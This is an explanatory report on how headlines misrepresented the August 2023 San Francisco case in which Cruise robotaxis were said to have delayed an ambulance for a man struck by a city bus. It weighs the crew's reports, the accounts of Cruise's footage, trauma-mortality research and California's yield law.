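# Misleading headlines about self-driving car incidents: the 2023 Cruise ambulance case

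## Robotaxis in San Francisco and what makes a headline misleading

On the night of 14 August 2023 a man was fatally injured on a street in San Francisco, and a paramedic reported that two driverless Cruise taxis had delayed the ambulance. The report became public at the end of the month, and headlines from California to Singapore linked the cars to his death. About two weeks later the city announced that one of its own buses had struck the man. It also said that the fire chief had not attributed the death to Cruise, as Gizmodo reported in *A Robotaxi Was Blamed for a San Francisco Man's Death*. Someone who saw only the headlines could easily have concluded that self-driving cars had killed a man, which nobody had shown.

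### What a robotaxi does at an emergency scene

In this report, an autonomous vehicle (AV), or self-driving car, is a car that drives itself with no human driver on board. A robotaxi is an AV that carries paying passengers, who summon it through an app. Two companies ran robotaxis in San Francisco in the summer of 2023. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had about 300 cars out at night and 100 by day. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had roughly 250, with about 100 operating at any one time, according to Reuters' *California agency approves San Francisco robotaxi expansion amid heavy opposition* (2023).

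Both companies designed their cars to detect emergency vehicles and give way to them. According to a Waymo guide quoted in the Sun Journal, the sensors recognise a police car or ambulance by its appearance, siren and lights. If the emergency vehicle is behind the robotaxi with its lights flashing, the robotaxi pulls over and stops once it finds a safe place. It can then unlock its doors and lower its windows so that Waymo's staff can talk to the officer outside. Cruise described a similar design, in which the cars yield "while following traffic rules". That condition matters because, by Cruise's own account in SFist's *Pedestrian Who Died in August Incident the SFFD Blamed on Cruise Vehicles* (2023), one of the two cars on 14 August waited for a green light before it cleared the area. Two months later, Cruise's *How We're Improving Emergency Vehicle and First Responder Interactions* announced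 an extra step, in which the cars slow to 70% of the speed limit at an early sign of a siren, before any emergency vehicle is in view. The cars at the scene in August presumably lacked that step.

When a self-driving car's software cannot find a safe path, it usually stops the car. This is sensible on an ordinary street, where a stationary car is unlikely to run anyone over and mainly delays other drivers. At a fire or a crash, however, the stopped car may block an ambulance. *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?*, published in the newsletter Understanding AI, calls this tendency to stop "a bias toward inaction" and describes Waymo and Cruise cars that sometimes stopped for minutes at a time at emergency scenes.

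A robotaxi that gets stuck depends on remote assistance from company staff, who can advise or direct the car from a distance and speak to people beside it. On 14 August, a police officer talked to a Cruise employee through one of the cars, and the company moved that car after the ambulance had left, according to The New York Times' *Driverless Taxis Blocked Ambulance in Fatal Accident, San Francisco Fire Dept. Says* (2023). If remote assistance fails, someone has to retrieve the vehicle in person. Cruise counted 177 such retrievals between January and 18 July 2023, and Waymo counted 58 in the first half of the year, according to Axios' *Robotaxis can now charge for 24/7 rides in San Francisco* (2023).

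San Francisco officials, who opposed the companies' expansion, thought this arrangement was too slow. In *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, a presentation to state regulators, the fire chief, her deputy, and police and transport officials argued that eye contact, gestures and speaking in person work much faster (Nicholson, Luttropp et al., 2023). They pointed out that an officer directing traffic cannot safely leave an intersection to discuss one car with a remote adviser, and that both companies, reviewing a sample of incidents, had cited errors by their own remote staff. By October 2023 Cruise was letting emergency crews move its cars themselves, a change The Drive covered in *Cruise's Solution to Robotaxis Blocking Emergency Vehicles*.

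### Who regulated Cruise and Waymo

San Francisco had less say over the robotaxis on its streets than either of the two state agencies that issued their permits. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided whether a company could put driverless cars on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decided whether the company could carry passengers in them and charge a fare. A company needed both permits to run a robotaxi service and had to get the DMV's first, as the CPUC (2023) explained in its announcement of the August vote.

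CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), which approved Cruise's expansion, explains in more detail which regulator was responsible for what. The DMV had authority over the cars' technical ability to drive safely, so the CPUC declined to cap the fleet's size or to narrow the area and hours that the DMV had already approved. Cities could enforce the state's vehicle code and their own ordinances, but they could not license robotaxis, and the CPUC refused to give them that power. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, collected crash reports from the companies. San Francisco and the CPUC both used these reports in arguing over Cruise's safety record.

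The two state permits were linked, so if the DMV suspended a company's permit, the company's place in the CPUC's programme lapsed automatically. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, three weeks after one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian in a separate crash. In its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the DMV declared the cars unsafe for public operation. General Motors ended Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

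This oversight had a gap that bears directly on the ambulance case. The companies had to report collisions to their regulators, The New York Times noted, but a car that merely stopped in the wrong place did not count as one. Nobody outside the companies had a full count of how often robotaxis got in the way of police, fire and ambulance crews.

### The vote of 10 August 2023

In June 2022, the CPUC issued Cruise its first permit to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. Cruise could run 30 cars on selected streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles per hour, and only when there was no heavy rain, fog or smoke. By the summer of 2023, it could also give free driverless rides across the whole city at any hour. Waymo could charge only when a safety driver, an employee ready to take over, was in the car.

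On 10 August 2023 the CPUC lifted these limits, allowing both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, with immediate effect. Mission Local (2023) reported that the commissioners voted three to one, with one absent, after six and a half hours of public comment. Disability advocates, business groups and some unions supported the change, while other unions, taxi drivers and the city's own agencies opposed it. John Reynolds, who had been Cruise's legal counsel until 2021, voted in favour and did not recuse himself. The legal bar on his voting had expired after one year. Genevieve Shiroma voted against. She wanted the companies to explain first how they would keep their cars from interfering at emergency scenes, and asked for a delay until 1 November.

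The CPUC's approval meant that Cruise had submitted the complete and reasonable passenger safety plan that the commission's rules required. The rules set no standard for performance on the road. The commission agreed with the city that unplanned stops and bad encounters with emergency crews were hazards, but it considered the city's accounts of incidents too anecdotal to change the result and promised to collect better data. Reynolds himself said that the data needed to compare the cars with human drivers did not yet exist.

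The regulators had expanded the service without settling the question that worried the fire department. The ambulance report came four days later. It would have been news at any time, but so soon after the decision it seemed to answer that question, and editors had to fit it into a headline of about a dozen words.

### How a headline is made

The reporter writes the article, but an editor usually writes the headline, often late in the process and with other stories waiting. The editor has to reduce perhaps a thousand words to one clause. In print, the column width limits the headline's length. Online, search pages and phone alerts cut off long headlines, so editors put the striking words first and the qualifications last, if they fit. An outlet may write separate headlines for its own page, search engines and social media, and a newspaper that buys the story can write another.

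The New York Times article appears under two slightly different headlines. One contains the words "Blocked Ambulance in Fatal Accident". The other, in the press coverage collected on OECD's *Cruise Robotaxis Block Ambulance, Contributing to Pedestrian Death in San Francisco* (2023), contains "Blocked Ambulance Response to Fatal Accident". The longer wording is clear, but a hurried reader of the shorter one could suppose that the taxis or the ambulance had been in the accident.

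Many people see a headline in a feed or an alert and never open the article, so they miss any correction or denial in it. Popular Science put Cruise's denial directly beneath its headline, *Self-driving taxis blocked an ambulance and the patient died*, but even a line that prominent may not appear when someone shares the link.

### Misleading, false, clickbait or incomplete

A headline is misleading if it leads an ordinary reader to believe more than the evidence supports, even if every word in it is true. Judging a headline therefore requires considering what readers would conclude from it.

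An invented case helps to distinguish misleading headlines from similar problems. A driverless shuttle stalls for two minutes outside a theatre without hitting anything. An hour later, the theatre cancels its play because the lead actor is ill. The manager, who hasn't heard the whole story, tells a reporter that the shuttle kept people out of the foyer. The following week, it turns out that the foyer doors had been locked the entire time.

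| Kind of headline | Invented example | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| False | "Driverless shuttle crashes into theatre" | There was no crash. |
| Misleading | "Theatre cancels play after driverless shuttle blocks entrance" | Both events happened, in that order, but most readers will assume that the first caused the second. |
| Clickbait | "What this driverless shuttle did outside a theatre left everyone speechless" | The writer holds back a dull fact, the two-minute stop, to win a click. |
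| Accurate, on an incomplete story | "Shuttle kept people out of foyer, theatre manager says" | The manager did say it. The locked doors had not yet come to light. |

Headlines like the misleading example are harder to correct than false ones because an editor can defend every word. An editor can fix the example by adding a fact (the actor's illness) or by removing the link between the two events.

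Clickbait is a technique for drawing readers in. A headline can be both clickbait and misleading, but clickbait doesn't always leave readers with a false belief. For example, a reader who clicks and finds a story about a stalled shuttle has mostly lost some time.

An accurate headline on an incomplete story is the hardest kind to judge fairly. If a newsroom could have learned about the locked doors with a phone call, the reporting is at fault. If nobody could have known, there may be no fault, at least on the day the story is published. But a headline that stays online without an update will begin to mislead new readers once the missing fact is known. Something like this happened in San Francisco. The New York Times wrote that a car had struck the man, and the city did not confirm until 12 September, some ten days later, that it was a bus.

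"Ordinary reader" is also a looser standard than it looks. A paramedic and a commuter may picture quite different things when they read that a car "blocked" an ambulance. An editor can guess what most people will conclude from a given wording, but that is an empirical question, and the guess can be wrong.

### Attribution and framing

Attribution is the part of a headline that identifies who makes the claim, such as "San Francisco Fire Dept. Says". The television station WTVF ran one of the headlines on the OECD page without it, "Person dies after 2 driverless cars block ambulance on way to hospital", and so asserted the blocking as fact. With an attribution, an outlet vouches only that the fire department said so, which is more accurate when the claim is in dispute, as this one was. An attributed headline can still mislead, because readers may take an official body's word as settled and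 because naming the department can suggest more authority than the source has. In this case the source was a report by a staff member at the scene, and the city later distinguished that report from the view of the fire chief.

Framing is the choice of which facts to present and how to word them, and it shapes what readers conclude. In the same week, two outlets covered the same dispute under different headlines. CNBC's was "Cruise disputes claim that its autonomous vehicle delayed first responders", and the Daily Mail's began "Two driverless taxis BLOCKED ambulance". CNBC's headline leads with the company's denial, while the Daily Mail's states the obstruction as fact. Editors can't avoid framing, because a dozen words will always leave out most of the facts, so framing isn't a fault in itself. It becomes one when the choice of facts leads readers to conclude more than the evidence supports.

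This can happen in a correction as easily as in the original story. The second half of Gizmodo's September headline was "But He Was Actually Hit By a City Bus". That was true, and readers needed to know it, but the words "but" and "actually" suggest that the bus clears the robotaxis. It does not do so by itself, because a delay can still make injuries inflicted by a bus harder to survive.

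## What the evidence shows about 14 August 2023

The man who died was Sammy Davis. He was 69 and homeless, according to Gizmodo, which drew on local reporting. Most early coverage did not name him, and little else about him has been published.

Much of what happened that night is undisputed. A bus run by Muni, the city's public transport service, struck Davis on Harrison Street near Seventh Street. An ambulance crew treated him at the scene and loaded him into the ambulance, while at least one Cruise robotaxi stood in the road ahead of them. The ambulance then drove 2.4 miles to Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital, where staff pronounced Davis dead 20 to 30 minutes after he arrived, The New York Times reported. Sources differ slightly on the time. Popular Science, citing the fire department, reported that responders arrived around 10:45 p.m., while the motoring site GM Authority (2023),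 citing NBC Bay Area, put the incident at about 11.

The disputes are mostly about the few minutes before the ambulance left. The evidence about those minutes comes from the crew's written reports and from cameras on the Cruise cars, and no public investigation appears to have compared the two.

### What the ambulance crew wrote

The day after the collision, one of the paramedics sent a report to the fire department's deputy chief of operations. Forbes obtained it through a public records request and broke the story on 31 August, the date given in the OECD's collection of coverage. Friedman, who otherwise sides firmly with Cruise, published the longest extracts in *A Bus Driver Killed a Man, the City Blamed Tech*, quoting several sentences from a copy with the paramedic's name blacked out.

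The paramedic wrote that when the crew arrived, two Cruise vehicles "had stopped and were not moving or leaving the scene", blocking "the only open lanes for egress from the call". Once the crew had prepared Davis for transport, they could not set off at first "due to the Cruise vehicles not moving". The paramedic then wrote the sentence that made the news, "This delay, no matter how minimal, contributed to a poor [patient] outcome". The paramedic also complained that Cruise's cars "continue to block ingress and egress to critical 911 calls".

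There was more than one eyewitness report, although Friedman referred to a single one. In *Patient dies after robotaxis block San Francisco ambulance*, written for the news site SFGate, Bindman counted several reports by responders, including two by members of the ambulance team. Silicon Republic's *US reports claim Cruise robotaxis delayed ambulance at fatal accident* (2023) also mentions two reports, whose writers both held that the cars had delayed transport and that the delay had contributed to the outcome. The two reports are not fully independent, because their writers had worked the same call.

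According to a crew report that Bindman read, an empty police car was also blocking the way out. Many later accounts omitted this. The ambulance waited while responders tried to move the Cruise cars by hand or to find an officer who could move the police car. In Bindman's summary, the report attributed the harm to the Cruise cars and the police car together, for "delaying the definitive care required in severe trauma cases".

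The crew were well placed to know some of this because they could see where the vehicles stood, knew that they were waiting, and treated Davis's injuries themselves. SFist reported that the paramedics recorded significant head trauma and severe injuries to his left leg, which needed a tourniquet to control the bleeding. Some early articles mentioned only the leg, but this doesn't contradict the crew's report of both injuries.

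The ambulance crew arrived after the collision, so they must have learned from someone else, or assumed, what had hit the patient. They also could not tell from outside whether a stationary robotaxi was stuck or waiting on purpose. The published extracts do not include the length of the delay, and the words "no matter how minimal" suggest that the paramedic was not relying on a specific figure. The claim that the delay contributed to the patient's death seems to rest on a general rule of emergency medicine, which the crew also cited, that badly injured patients should reach a hospital as fast as possible.

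### What the Cruise footage showed

Cruise let several news organisations watch its video of the scene but refused to publish it, saying it was proprietary, so everyone else has had to rely on reporters' accounts. GM Authority reported that NBC Bay Area viewed 13 minutes of the video and found that it matched Cruise's description. SFist (2023) noted on 3 September that the television station KRON4 had also watched it.

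The New York Times reported that one Cruise car appeared to have left before the crew loaded Davis into the ambulance, and that the other stayed in the right lane until after the ambulance had gone. It also reported that other vehicles, including a different ambulance, passed to the right of the stopped car. The ambulance carrying Davis passed the car about 90 seconds after the crew had loaded him.

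For *San Francisco Fire Dept.: Person Dies After Robotaxi Blocked Ambulance*, the San Francisco Standard reviewed video and other data from Cruise and counted three of the company's cars, two of which drove off. The ambulance pulled up behind the third and did not try to pass it on the right, where traffic was still moving. Instead, responders moved a fire truck so that the ambulance could get by on the left. Cruise told the Standard that it had offered the footage to city officials, who had not watched it by the morning of Saturday 2 September. It is not publicly known whether they watched it later.

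News reports repeat the figure of 90 seconds but count from different moments. The New York Times counted from when Davis was in the ambulance. The Standard counted from when the crew put him on the stretcher, which would make the wait inside the ambulance shorter. In both versions, the 90 seconds include time the crew would have needed to settle Davis and pull away even on an empty street. If the reporters described the video correctly, the stopped car delayed the ambulance by less than 90 seconds at that stage, and possibly by much less.

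Cruise's own account was more favorable to the company. In a statement printed in KTVU's *San Francisco Fire Department says Cruise cars hindered life-saving efforts*, it said that the ambulance "left the scene immediately" once Davis was inside and that the car had never impeded it. Leaving after ninety seconds may be quick for an emergency scene, but it isn't immediate, and an ambulance that waits for someone to move a fire truck has been obstructed in some way.

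### Which lanes were open

Part of the conflict between the crew's account and the footage disappears when the accounts are put in time order. The paramedic's statement that two Cruise cars were in the only open lanes describes the scene on arrival. The reporters' descriptions of a free lane refer to later, when the ambulance was getting ready to leave and at least one car had gone, so both could be accurate.

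The positions of the cars fit this reading. According to The New York Times's summary of the fire department's report, the two Cruise cars were in the right two lanes of a four-lane, one-way street. If the car in the far right lane was the one that drove away, the car that stayed would have had an empty lane to its right. That would explain how traffic could pass it on the right, even though the newspaper also described it as being in "the right lane". This is only an inference, since nobody seems to have published a diagram or a frame of the video.

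The accounts still partly conflict. The paramedic wrote that Cruise "vehicles", in the plural, kept the crew from leaving after they had prepared Davis for transport, but reporters who watched the video saw only one car still there. The paramedic may have summarized several minutes in one sentence or misremembered, or the second car may have left just as the crew were finishing. Whether there were two Cruise cars or three matters less, since a third could have driven through without blocking anyone, and Cruise itself spoke of two.

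It is also unclear why the ambulance did not use the free lane. According to Silicon Republic, Forbes suggested that a vehicle of its size might not have got through as easily as the cars did. The other ambulance that passed on the right counts against this, although it may have approached from a better angle or at a quieter moment. An ambulance directly behind a stopped car needs room to swing out, and moving traffic in the next lane can take up that room. The published accounts contain no explanation from the driver.

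The crew's reports and the footage do agree that somebody had to move an emergency vehicle before the ambulance could leave. The crew mentioned a police car, and the Standard's reporters saw a fire truck. Responders may have moved both. Either way, parked emergency vehicles blocked the left exit, as is routine at a crash, and a robotaxi at least partly obstructed the right one.

### Why the last car stayed

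SFGate and KTVU, following the fire department, described the cars as stalled. Cruise said the car that remained had stopped "to yield to first responders who are directing traffic", which would look the same as a stall to a bystander.

The police officer's conversation with a Cruise employee through the car does not settle which was right. The crew wrote in one report that the police also tried and failed to take over the cars manually, according to Silicon Republic. If so, people at the scene wanted at least one of the cars to move and could not move it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was simply following their directions. But it is unclear whether the officer asked for the car to move while the ambulance was waiting, or reached the employee only when the ambulance was already pulling out. Cruise's recordings and its log of the call could presumably settle this, but neither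 is public.

### Leaving the scene or reaching Davis

Several outlets reported a different, more serious delay, in which the cars kept the ambulance from reaching Davis. SFist's 3 September article said the ambulance was unable to respond to the scene because of the two cars, then quoted the paramedic about being unable to leave it. Silicon Republic also described an ambulance trying to reach the patient.

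The quoted parts of the crew's reports do not support this version. They describe a crew that arrived, treated Davis and then could not get out. The confusion may come from the paramedic's general complaint about "ingress and egress", which concerned Cruise's record across the city. GM Authority left out "and egress" when it quoted that sentence, so the complaint seemed to be only about arriving.

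The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told The New York Times that "seconds matter" and that the problem was that responders could not get to the patient. Her statement is harder to dismiss. She may have had information that never reached the press, or she may have been talking about robotaxis in general, as she often did that summer. No published record from the night supports the claim that responders were delayed in reaching Davis.

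### How the bus came to light

The death was public before the story about the robotaxis. On 25 August the pedestrian safety group Walk San Francisco (2023), in a statement about another fatal crash, mentioned that a pedestrian had died at Harrison and Seventh on the 14th. Forbes and others covered the case a week later and wrote that a car had hit him. Cruise made the same mistake, referring in its statement to "a human driven car". The company had cameras at the scene, so its error suggests that they did not capture the collision, or that nobody at Cruise had recognised it in the footage. Cruise said the cars "encountered an active emergency scene", which would mean that they arrived after the collision.

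On Tuesday 12 September the fire department and the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), which runs Muni, issued a joint statement. The full text does not appear to be public, but several outlets quoted it at length. According to the passages in SFist, the bus was standing on Harrison Street when Davis "began crossing the street midblock near the rear of the bus". As the bus moved off, "the pedestrian fell and was struck by the bus". The agencies said neither the driver nor the passengers were aware of "the pedestrian's presence, his fall, or his contact with the bus".

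This last point helps to explain the earlier confusion, because nobody on the bus would have known there was anything to report. The quoted passages do not explain how or when the agencies identified the bus. A day earlier, on 11 September, San Francisco (2023), acting through the SFMTA and two other agencies, asked the CPUC to reconsider Cruise's expansion. The application describes several Cruise incidents since the 10 August vote, including ten cars that stalled in North Beach, one that drove into wet concrete and one that collided with a fire truck. It leaves out the 14 August ambulance incident, by then the best known, except perhaps as one of the "more than 75" fire department reports in its running total. The application does not explain the omission. The city may already have known about the bus, or its lawyers may have preferred cases that Cruise was not contesting.

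In the rest of the joint statement, quoted by Friedman, SFMTA spokesman Stephen Chun wrote that news coverage based on "an internal report from an SFFD [fire department] staff member on the scene" had suggested that the fire chief attributed the death to interference by Cruise's cars. Chun called this inaccurate and added, "The San Francisco Fire Chief has not attributed this pedestrian death to Cruise AVs."

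This narrow denial concerns only what one official had said. It is consistent with her published remarks, which were scathing about Cruise but did not claim that its cars had killed Davis. In the quoted passages, the agencies did not address whether a robotaxi had delayed the ambulance, and they neither endorsed nor withdrew the crew's reports. The department had earlier "confirmed the report" to The New York Times, which may have meant only that the document was genuine. Friedman wrote that the city had "definitively rejected" claims of Cruise's involvement, and Gizmodo wrote that officials had cleared the company of fault. Cruise's reply was closer to the agencies' wording, thanking the chief for clarifying that the department had "not attributed this to Cruise".

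| Fact | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A Muni bus struck Davis | Joint statement, quoted by SFist | Agreed since 12 September; earlier reports said a car |
| Two Cruise cars stood in the right two lanes when the crew arrived | Fire department report, in The New York Times | Number disputed; the Standard counted three at the scene |
| One Cruise car remained when the ambulance left | Footage, in The New York Times and the Standard | Disputed; the paramedic wrote of "vehicles" |
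| Traffic was passing to the right of that car | Footage, in the same two outlets | Agreed among reporters who saw it; unknown whether the ambulance could have followed |
| Responders had to move an emergency vehicle | Police car in Bindman; fire truck in the Standard | Agreed that one moved; unclear which, or whether both did |
| The ambulance got past after about 90 seconds | Footage, in The New York Times and the Standard | Starting point disputed |
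| The remaining car was yielding, not stuck | Cruise, in KTVU | Disputed |
| Cruise cars delayed the crew in reaching Davis | Fire chief, in The New York Times | Unknown; the quoted crew reports describe only a delay in leaving |
| Davis had severe leg and head injuries | Paramedics, in SFist | Agreed |

### The official record of the death

City records support the account of the bus. The San Francisco Police Department's *Safe Streets for All* (2024), a presentation on traffic enforcement and deaths in 2023, lists a collision between a Muni bus and a pedestrian at Harrison and Seventh. It gives the main factor as a section of the vehicle code on pedestrians outside a crosswalk, which matches the agencies' description of Davis crossing midblock but does not explain why Davis fell. The police marked these findings as preliminary, made when an officer wrote the crash report. They cited the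 same section in five of the city's 26 traffic deaths that year, more than any other section, according to the San Francisco Department of Public Health's *Vision Zero Traffic Fatalities* (2024).

The police also included his death in the city's Vision Zero count, the official tally for its campaign to end traffic deaths. The count covers only people who die from crash injuries within 30 days of the crash, so the city attributes his death to the collision. But it includes these deaths regardless of how long the victim waited for care, so the listing neither supports nor weakens the crew's claim about the delay.

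A medical examiner's finding would give more detail about how Davis died, but none appears to be public. Vision Zero SF's *2023 Traffic Fatality Monthly Report* (2023) used the examiner's records and police reports to count three pedestrians killed in August, but it gives only totals. The public record therefore does not show whether Davis died from blood loss, his head injury or both. The cause of death would affect how much difference a minute or so could have made.

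## Presence, delay, contribution, cause and blame

A headline that connects the Cruise cars with Davis's death can leave readers believing any of six claims. The weakest is that the cars were there, and the strongest is that Cruise was to blame for the death. These claims are easy to confuse. The OECD's monitor, which classifies news stories about AI automatically, classified an article about the blocked ambulance as a case where the cars' failure "directly led to harm to a person", though even the crew had written only that the delay "contributed".

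| Claim | What it means in this case | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | A Cruise car was at the scene while the crew worked. | Footage or a witness |
| Obstruction | The car took up space that the ambulance needed in order to leave. | The position of each vehicle and the room between them |
| Delay | The ambulance left later than it would have without the car. | A timeline, and an estimate of when it would otherwise have left |
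| Contribution | The delay made Davis's death more likely, or his condition worse, even if he might have died anyway. | Medical evidence on how delay affects patients with similar injuries |
| But-for cause | Davis would have lived if the ambulance had not been late. | Evidence about his own injuries that shows he would have survived |
| Blame | Cruise caused harm and fell short of what was required of it. | Proof of harm, a standard of conduct, and proof that Cruise missed it |

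Each of the first five claims includes the ones above it, so evidence against a delay would also count against the claims of contribution and but-for cause. Blame is different because it involves a judgement about conduct. A driver whose engine dies in front of an ambulance may be a but-for cause of a death without deserving blame, while a driver who ignores a siren has behaved badly even if the patient recovers fully.

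### How far the evidence reaches on obstruction and delay

Cruise said its cars were at the scene, so their presence is not in dispute. The most detailed account of whether they blocked the ambulance comes from Understanding AI, whose reporter saw Cruise's footage and drew a diagram of the street. It places two Cruise cars in the same lane, one in front of the other, with traffic squeezing past on the right throughout. A fire truck had closed the left lanes to protect the crash site. The ambulance pulled up behind the rear Cruise car, which did not move for more than six minutes.

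This contradicts the fire department's report, which put the cars in two different lanes. It also means the right lane was open from the start, not only after the first car drove off. But the reporter was not sure the lane was wide enough for an ambulance. The rear car therefore obstructed the ambulance in a limited sense: it stood directly in the way, and the driver had to go around it. Whether it also blocked the last usable exit depends on the width of the right lane, which nobody seems to have measured.

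A delay is harder to establish because it requires a comparison with something that did not happen. Suppose the rear car had driven off with the front one. The ambulance could then have gone straight ahead without the fire truck backing up, but the crew would still have spent some time securing Davis. If that took as long as moving the truck, the car did not delay them. If they were ready to leave as soon as they had loaded him, the car delayed them for the whole time between loading him and leaving, which was about 90 seconds according to The New York Times and about a minute according to Understanding AI.

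The crew wrote that they were ready to leave but could not, and somebody had to move a truck. So there was probably a delay of between a few seconds and a minute and a half.

Bindman found that one of the crew's reports also mentioned an empty police car. If it was in another lane, moving either the police car or the robotaxi would have freed the ambulance, so each was a but-for cause of the delay. A headline that mentions only the robotaxis would then be accurate about them but leave out the other cause.

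### What 90 seconds does to the chance of dying

Whether the delay contributed to the death is a medical question, and research on such delays concerns large groups of patients. Gauss, Ageron and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Prehospital Time to In-Hospital Trauma Mortality*, studied about 10,000 injured adults in the Paris region and the northern French Alps. Among patients who reached the hospital within half an hour of the medical team's arrival at the scene, 5.3% died there, compared with 19.4% of those who took three hours or more.

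Some of that gap arises because the worst injured need more treatment before they can travel. Crews put a breathing tube into 13% of the patients who reached the hospital within an hour, but into 46% of those who took more than two. Gauss and colleagues therefore adjusted for age, sex, blood pressure, level of consciousness and severity of injury. After that, each additional ten minutes went with 4% higher odds of death. Without the adjustment the figure was 9%. (A summary box in the paper gives 8%, which matches neither result.)

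Odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving, so 4% higher odds does not mean four more deaths per hundred patients. Nobody has published an estimate of Davis's chances, so assume that he had a 50% chance of dying even if the ambulance had left promptly. The calculation then runs as follows:

- A 50% chance of dying means odds of 1.
- Ninety seconds is 0.15 of ten minutes, so the delay multiplies the odds by 1.04 to the power of 0.15, which is about 1.0059.
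- Odds of 1.0059 correspond to a chance of 1.0059 ÷ 2.0059, or about 50.15%.

The delay raises the chance of death by about 0.15 of a percentage point. If 680 patients in this condition each waited an extra 90 seconds, one more would be expected to die. The assumed 50% chance of death favours the crew's claim, because a given change in the odds moves the probability most when the chances are even. If Davis's chance of dying was 10% or 90%, the same delay adds only about 0.05 of a point.

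Other estimates give somewhat larger effects for patients who may be more sensitive to delay. *Prehospital times and outcomes for hypotensive trauma patients in Sweden* (Limbäck, Lapidus and Bäckström, 2026) covered 3,740 people with low blood pressure at the scene, a common sign of serious blood loss. About a quarter died within 30 days, and the odds of death rose by 0.5% per minute. For bleeding in the abdomen, which a crew cannot stop by pressing on it, two medical reviews, *Efficacy of direct-to-operating room trauma resuscitation* and *The Pathophysiology and Management of Hemorrhagic Shock in the Polytrauma Patient*, cite a rise in mortality of about 1% for every three minutes that surgery is delayed. The table treats that as one percentage point and otherwise assumes a 50% chance of death without the delay.

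| Estimate | Patients | Added by 90 seconds | Added by ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss and colleagues, adjusted | Injured adults in France | 0.15 points | 1.0 points |
| The same, at the top of the margin of error | Injured adults in France | 0.25 points | 1.7 points |
| Limbäck and colleagues | Swedish patients with low blood pressure | 0.19 points | 1.2 points |
| 1% per three minutes | Patients bleeding in the abdomen | 0.5 points | 3.3 points |

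The true figure could also be zero. *Association between prehospital time and outcome of trauma patients* (2020), which covered four Asian countries, found no significant link between prehospital time and death within 30 days. However, only 1.1% of its patients died, so a small effect on deaths would have been hard to detect. Longer prehospital times were associated with worse recovery among the patients as a whole. *Beyond the Golden Hour* found no significant link between transport time alone and mortality among severely injured patients.

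### Limits of the calculation

All of these studies were observational. Their adjustments may not fully account for differences in severity, which would make longer times look more dangerous than they are. If crews hurry most with the patients who are closest to death, the studies could instead understate the danger. The French ambulances also carried doctors, who can do more for a patient at the scene than a San Francisco paramedic crew normally can, so a minute at the scene may not have had the same effect on patients in the two places.

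The tourniquet on Davis's leg was meant to control the bleeding until surgeons could treat it, so his head injury may have mattered more. *Identifying patients with time-sensitive injuries* (2019) found that mortality rose with prehospital time among patients who had low blood pressure and among those who were deeply unconscious. Davis may have belonged to either group, but his blood pressure and level of consciousness are not public. Gauss and colleagues looked separately at deaths from bleeding and deaths from head injury, and found no significant link between prehospital time and death in either case after adjustment. They noted that their data left out everyone who died before reaching a hospital, which could hide some of the effect of time on deaths from bleeding.

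The 90 seconds is also an upper limit rather than a measured delay, and it excludes any time lost earlier. If the fire chief was right that responders had trouble getting to Davis, those minutes would add to the delay, at roughly 0.1 of a point each on the French figures. A responder who is trying to move a robotaxi is also not helping with the patient, and the departure time does not reflect that lost help.

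Even with generous allowances for all this, the added risk is small. Two emergency physicians, who practised in Virginia and New York, told Understanding AI that a one-minute delay would be unlikely to make a difference to someone as badly hurt as Davis. Neither had treated him.

### Do seconds matter?

A week before the collision, fire chief Jeanine Nicholson and other city officials made a general argument about emergencies to the state's regulators. They said that every second can separate life from death. Their slides gave the examples of a fire, which can double in size in a minute, and a heart attack, in which heart muscle dies while the patient waits. Nicholson anticipated the objection that 55 reports of interference were not many and replied that anyone the department failed to reach was "one person too many", Bindman reported.

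This is a good argument for keeping robotaxis out of the way. A crew cannot tell in advance when a minute will decide a patient's outcome, so the only workable rule is to clear the road for every patient. The calculation above partly supports her. An added risk of one in 680 is tiny for one person, but people would die if such delays became routine in a large city.

The same argument cannot show whether the delay caused one man's death. If 1,000 patients with even chances of survival were all delayed by 90 seconds, the French figures imply that about 501.5 of them would die on average, instead of 500. For a delayed patient who died, and about whom nothing else is known, the chance that the delay made the difference is therefore about 3 in 1,000, assuming that a delay never saves anybody. With the figure for abdominal bleeding, the chance is about 1 in 100. Neither is nearly high enough to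 show that Davis would have lived without the delay.

The paramedic's statement that the delay, "no matter how minimal, contributed" to the outcome could mean two things. If it means that the delay raised the risk, it is probably true, but the same would be true of almost any delay to almost any badly injured patient. If it means that the delay helped cause Davis's death, the crew could have known this only from information about his injuries that no published record contains. Readers of a headline that repeats "contributed" cannot tell which the paramedic meant.

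### What the law required of the cars

Assigning blame requires a standard of conduct, and the obvious one is California's rule on yielding to emergency vehicles. The California Vehicle Code's *Section 21806* (2024), whose wording dates from 1996, applies when an emergency vehicle approaches with its siren on and a red light showing. Unless a traffic officer directs otherwise, every other driver must give way, pull over immediately to the right-hand edge of the road, clear of any intersection, and "remain stopped until the authorized emergency vehicle has passed".

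The rule does not clearly apply to the scene. The ambulance was not approaching anyone while its crew loaded the patient, and no published account mentions whether its siren was on when it was ready to leave. The rule more plausibly applied some minutes earlier, when the ambulance drove up behind the rear Cruise car. If its siren was sounding then, the car should have moved to the edge of the road before stopping. Instead, it stopped in a traffic lane with another lane open beside it.

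Cruise told KTVU that the car was yielding to responders who were directing traffic, a defence that falls under the exception. Staying put was legally required if a police officer had told the car to wait, but illegal if an officer had told it to move. The public evidence does not show which instruction, if either, an officer gave.

Nicholson and colleagues cited another section of the code, which forbids leaving any vehicle, attended or not, in an intersection, on a crosswalk or within 15 feet of a fire station's driveway. No published account puts the car in any of those places.

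The lack of a traffic ticket doesn't show whether Cruise was at fault. A human driver who fails to yield faces a $490 fine and a point on their licence, according to the city's slides. But driverless cars had "gotten away with it" for years, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, because the police had no procedure for citing a car without a driver.

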